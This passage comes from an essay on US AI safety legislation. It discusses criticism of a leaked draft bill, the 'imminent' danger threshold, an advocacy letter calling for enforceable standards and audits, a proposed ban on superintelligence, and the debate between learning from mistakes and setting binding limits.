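Supporters of strict rules were furious about that draft. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law, and that passing a weak bill could prevent Congress from passing a stronger one later. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

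The word "imminent" is a serious weakness. Suppose evaluators think a model has a 2% chance of helping someone kill a million people within the next few years. The expected number of deaths is 20,000, but a court could easily decide that the danger is not imminent. By the time the danger was imminent, thieves might have copied the model.

In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, argued that transparency was not enough. They wanted the government, rather than companies, to set enforceable safety standards, and they wanted compulsory independent audits. They wrote that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They also asked Congress to leave states free to go further, which would give the public some protection if federal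 officials failed to act.

*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) goes further and calls for a ban on superintelligence instead of waiting for another warning. A ban would be simpler than deciding how fast capabilities may grow, but regulators would still have to define superintelligence and recognise when a system under development was approaching it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's approach depends on society surviving its mistakes and learning from them. The aftermath of the Hugging Face attack fits this approach reasonably well, since OpenAI published reports and strengthened its safeguards, and other companies could learn from what went wrong. People who want binding limits fear a first mistake that nobody can repair. If that is a real possibility, governments can't wait until after a disaster to learn which rules they needed.
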